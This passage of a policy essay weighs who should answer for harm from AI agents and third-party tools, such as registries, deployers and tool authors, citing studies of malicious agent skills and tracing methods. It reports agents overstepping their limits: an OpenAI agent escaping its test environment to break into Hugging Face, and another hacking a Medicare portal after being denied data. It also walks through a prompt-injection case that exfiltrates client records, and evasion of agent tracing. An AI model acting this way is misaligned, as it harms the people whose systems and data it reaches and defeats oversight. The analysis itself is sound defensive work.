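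When Edelman's study first circulated, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that certified sites were safer than others. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal did not cover. A site could send its customers hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. A certificate that covers only an agent's handling of data could mislead people in the same way.

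Stricter checks may work better. The staff of a rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only three of the 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy. But with so few sites, the advantage was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones, so it may be difficult to check a large catalogue of tools this carefully.

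The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC's final order (2015) also forbade it to misrepresent its certification process. Chan and colleagues go further than the FTC, writing that TRUSTe often carried out no checks at all. The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's own promises, not what the certified sites did to their visitors. By the same reasoning, a company that certifies agents or tools might have to answer for checks it advertised but never made, even if it owed nothing for the harm an agent or tool caused.

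### Which side has to prove itself

Most of these measures help tools check agents rather than the other way around. The bank can examine the agent's identifier, but the agent has no similar way to examine the invoice tool. Chan and colleagues often compare their proposals to HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, but in HTTPS the website presents a certificate and the visitor's browser checks it. In the proposals for agents, the agent is the visitor, and it usually has to present the certificate.

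The same technology could let agents check tools. A tool could carry a signed ID with its author's confirmed identity, its version number and its past incidents, and an agent's software could refuse any tool without one. In the invoice case, this would have exposed an outsider who altered the tool's text on its way to the agent. It would probably not have exposed an intruder who had taken over the author's account and could sign the update as the author. Someone would have had to examine the update itself to catch that.

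Better information would still not settle who should pay. Chan and colleagues say that identity binding does not by itself determine how to allocate liability for what agents do, and they cite Kolt's work on that question. Suppose a court can establish from the logs that an intruder used the author's account, that the deployer had no rule against sending out client records, and that the registry had ignored a complaint two days earlier. It would still need a test like Kolt's, based on what each party could have prevented, to divide the loss among the author, the deployer and the registry.

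## Should the hosts of tools check them? The disagreements and the evidence

None of the four works gives marketplaces or registries a duty to vet the tools they list, so the registry's share of the loss in the invoice case is the hardest to work out. Some proposals come close. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that could list an agent's tools, but they do not ask who should examine those tools. Kolt includes the designers of an agent's parts among those who might be liable, but a registry only lists those parts.

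The table separates what the authors propose from what it would mean for the invoice case, which is an inference.

| Party | What the authors propose | Inference for the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Shavit and colleagues: give agents sensible defaults | At fault only if the agreed baseline included training against hidden instructions |
| Deployer | Shavit and colleagues: require approval for high-stakes actions and show users what tools return. Chan and colleagues: monitor and keep logs | The main candidate, because it let the agent send client records out without approval |
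| User | Shavit and colleagues: check that the agent suits the task | A small share, since the firm's staff never saw the hidden lines |
| Tool provider | Chan and colleagues: keep logs and ask agents for identifiers. Kolt: designers of an agent's parts may be liable | Fully to blame if the author wrote the lines; otherwise to blame for any carelessness with the account |
| Tool host | No specific duty | Little to answer for before the first report, more if it left the tool listed afterwards |

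### A company store and a community registry

Kolt's test is based on each party's ability to prevent a harm and its resources to repair it, so it would be stricter for some hosts than for others. The official MCP registry and OpenAI's plugin directory can both remove a bad tool, but OpenAI has far more money and checks much more.

The official registry is a community project, and its users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*. Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They rely on code repositories and other marketplaces for closer checks. When they delete an entry, its description stays available with the status "deleted", and marketplaces that copied the entry can decide whether to drop it. The policy has no procedure for warning people who have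 already installed the tool. In the MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025), the maintainers disclaim responsibility for the listed servers and recommend that users evaluate each one themselves.

OpenAI's directory serves ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must verify their identity and prove that they control the server's domain. They also supply five test cases in which the tool should work and three in which it should not act, and a review team decides whether to accept the tool. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. If a tool's description changes, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. That rule would probably have stopped the WhatsApp attack that the NSA described, in which a server switched to a malicious description after installation.

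OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid hidden side effects and descriptions that direct unauthorised data transfers. They also bar plugins that execute money transfers, so a tool that reads invoices might be accepted, but one that pays them would not.

The attack in the invoice case could still get past the daily scan, because the hidden lines were in the tool's results rather than its description. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the server's code. Developers can change what a tool returns without a new review if the change fits the published definition, and server changes take effect before a scan can find them.

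OpenAI also runs the agents that call these tools, so it receives the results, which never reach a registry. Much of its responsibility under Kolt's test would therefore come from deploying the agents. A store that only listed tools for other companies' agents would receive almost as little information after installation as the official registry does. Neither kind of host would have much excuse for ignoring a detailed complaint, since removing one entry takes little effort.

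### Who can best stop a bad tool?

Shavit and colleagues rely mainly on deployers to prevent harm, while the official registry relies largely on marketplaces. Researchers have now measured how well some marketplaces do this.

Most of the 2026 measurements concern agent skills rather than MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has. The rates for MCP tools may differ, but their hosts have a similar problem because they also list strangers' work that can steer an agent.

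Confirmed attacks are rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) screened 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16%. The researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that looked suspicious in a first pass, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness*, so they may have missed some. One actor, who used templates to impersonate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after these outside researchers reported them.

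Malicious skills may return after a host removes them. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub, reports that attackers republished the same skill under new names and accounts.

The marketplaces' own scanners may greatly overstate the problem. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and found that scanners flagged 46.8% of those on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then compared flagged skills with the software projects they came from, to see whether the suspicious behaviour made sense there. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

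That method would be weak against the invoice attack, because an intruder's update to a respected tool comes from a respected project. Holzbauer and colleagues found a related danger in marketplaces, which listed 121 skills from seven abandoned code repositories that an outsider could take over. One of these skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

Scanners also miss attacks. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers reviewed 620 skills that their own scanner had flagged and confirmed 400 as malicious. They found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which all say they run security checks.

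These counts also depend on what researchers call malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), researchers scanned 134,934 skills and reviewed a sample of those flagged. They found 82 that hid a harmful payload behind a useful function, and counted security-testing tools separately because whether those are malicious depends on context. A harmless-looking skill can contain instructions for the agent to download an openly malicious one, so a host that examines each skill on its own may miss the attack.

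When attacks are this rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 tools, 160 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 152 malicious tools and 4,992 harmless ones, so about 97% of its warnings would be false. A large company could pay people to review the roughly 5,000 warnings, but a registry run by volunteers probably could not review them all. If the volunteers removed every flagged tool, they would shut out thousands of honest authors.

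Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces also check what a skill can do, whatever its author intends. In July and August 2026 they used a language model to read the files of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, and selected skills for test runs without first filtering for suspicious ones. The system classified about one in twenty as a threat, though the researchers had not finished checking those results by hand. Seven in ten showed at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or reading files. Authors can declare which tools a skill uses, but only 770 did so, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill could do.

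A host could publish a capability profile for each tool without accusing anyone, and deployers could use the profiles to decide which actions need approval. A profile would have given little warning in the invoice case, because the tool needed no unusual access of its own.

Hosts can easily remove a tool once someone has identified it as harmful, but they can't easily notice when a remote server starts returning something different. Deployers can see the new text and require approval before records leave the firm. Researchers could test this division of work by replaying known attacks against both a marketplace's scanner and a deployer's safeguards. If the scanner stopped most attacks without blocking many harmless tools, the case for making hosts check everything they list would be much stronger.

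### Can anyone trace the harm?

Chan and colleagues want agents to carry identifiers. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace agents without them, as long as the agents use a model hosted by a company that keeps logs.

Suppose an unknown agent is harassing a shop's support desk. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an invented reference code in a message that the agent will read. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code ends up in the model company's logs. The authorised body then gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches for the session and the account behind it. The search does not reveal other customers' conversations to the authorised body.

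An operator who wants to hide can rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. To detect these operators, Chocron and colleagues use ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. They secretly pick five features, and the model company looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of them. The operator may know the full list of possible features but doesn't know which five are in use.

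| Setting | Traced, no evasion | Traced when the operator rewrites every listed feature it finds | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting works well in conversations, but the operator loses some details. In a test with nine features, rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, and a scammer's agent might need those details.

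Even a 1.5% rate of false matches would produce about 150 wrong matches if 10,000 conversations fell within the time window. A stricter setting with nine features cut the rate to 0.2%, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The model company would therefore need other evidence before suspending anyone. The tests used synthetic conversations and purpose-built hacking challenges, so the method may perform differently on real traffic.

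Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that shows why tracing is needed. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic, and the two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations came together.

The breach of an Australian government website in the same year involved a different kind of delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

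OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

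An agent identifier could have told the portal's staff whom to contact in June, but only if they had noticed the intrusion. Chocron and colleagues' method could have used a distinctive piece of text that the agent had read, such as a list of the portal's files, as a search term, but it would also have depended on someone knowing when to search. A reporting deadline might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but neither of these measures would have, because by then OpenAI already knew whose agent it was.

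The new protocol would not help in the invoice case either, since it traces agents, not tool developers. OpenAI's identity checks on developers would at least give investigators a name, but it might belong to another victim whose account an intruder had taken over.

Tracing needs to be tested outside the laboratory to show how far it can be relied on. In a useful trial, online services would report a mix of real and staged incidents to several model companies, without telling them which agents were responsible. The organisers would measure how often each company found the right account, how long it took and how many innocent customers it matched. They would also need to know how many harmful agents run on models that no outside company hosts, since the method can't trace those.

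### Should the duties be voluntary or legal?

Chan and colleagues would start with voluntary standards, but these cover agent identifiers, not tool hosts. Hosts have little official guidance to build on. Raji and Bashir found no formal framework dedicated to agentic AI outside Singapore.

The EU's AI Act covers some suppliers of tools. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and a supplier whose tools or components go into it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 would probably have little effect in the invoice case, because a bookkeeping agent would probably not count as high-risk and a registry that only lists a tool may not count as supplying it.

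The argument for host liability is that hosts can act against attackers whom the law cannot reach. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in 1986 that "gatekeepers", parties who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, should sometimes be held liable. Such liability makes sense where ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper can detect the wrong at reasonable cost. The first condition seems to hold for attackers who republish malicious skills under new accounts. Users also have difficulty protecting themselves, because they seldom see what a skill can do before they install it.

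The law on defective goods offers some precedent. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that an outside company had sold through its site. Amazon had taken the payment, stored the battery and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), because Amazon had never owned the product. California law governs the official MCP registry's terms, but the registry takes no payment and stores no code, so it resembles Amazon much less than a paid store would. Both cases also concerned physical injuries, and a court might treat leaked records differently.

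Opponents can reply that hosts fail Kraakman's second condition, since current scanners raise many false alarms and still miss attacks. A host that had to pay for every bad tool might list only large companies' tools, or close if it had no money. That would concentrate power in a few approved companies, and Chan and colleagues already fear that rules on agents could do the same. If hosts were liable only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason not to check for them.

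A duty to act on credible reports would avoid much of this problem. The host would have to investigate a detailed complaint within a set time, remove a malicious tool and warn marketplaces that copied the entry. It would not have to pay for every attack it failed to detect. A company store with paid reviewers could also have a duty to check tools before listing them. The TRUSTe case suggests that any host could answer for checks that it advertised but did not make.

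The removal of all 157 reported skills suggests that a legal duty to respond would be a small burden on responsible hosts, but also that they may not need one. The Medicare breach is better evidence for legal deadlines, although those would apply to OpenAI as the agent's operator, not to a tool host. According to Information Age, the breach has put the Australian government in a stronger position to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

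If some countries impose a legal duty on hosts and others don't, researchers could compare how quickly marketplaces remove malicious tools, how many legitimate tools they remove by mistake and how many small registries close. A duty would be hard to justify if hosts without one responded just as quickly. If they were much slower, or ignored reports from people who weren't security researchers, the case for a duty would be strong.
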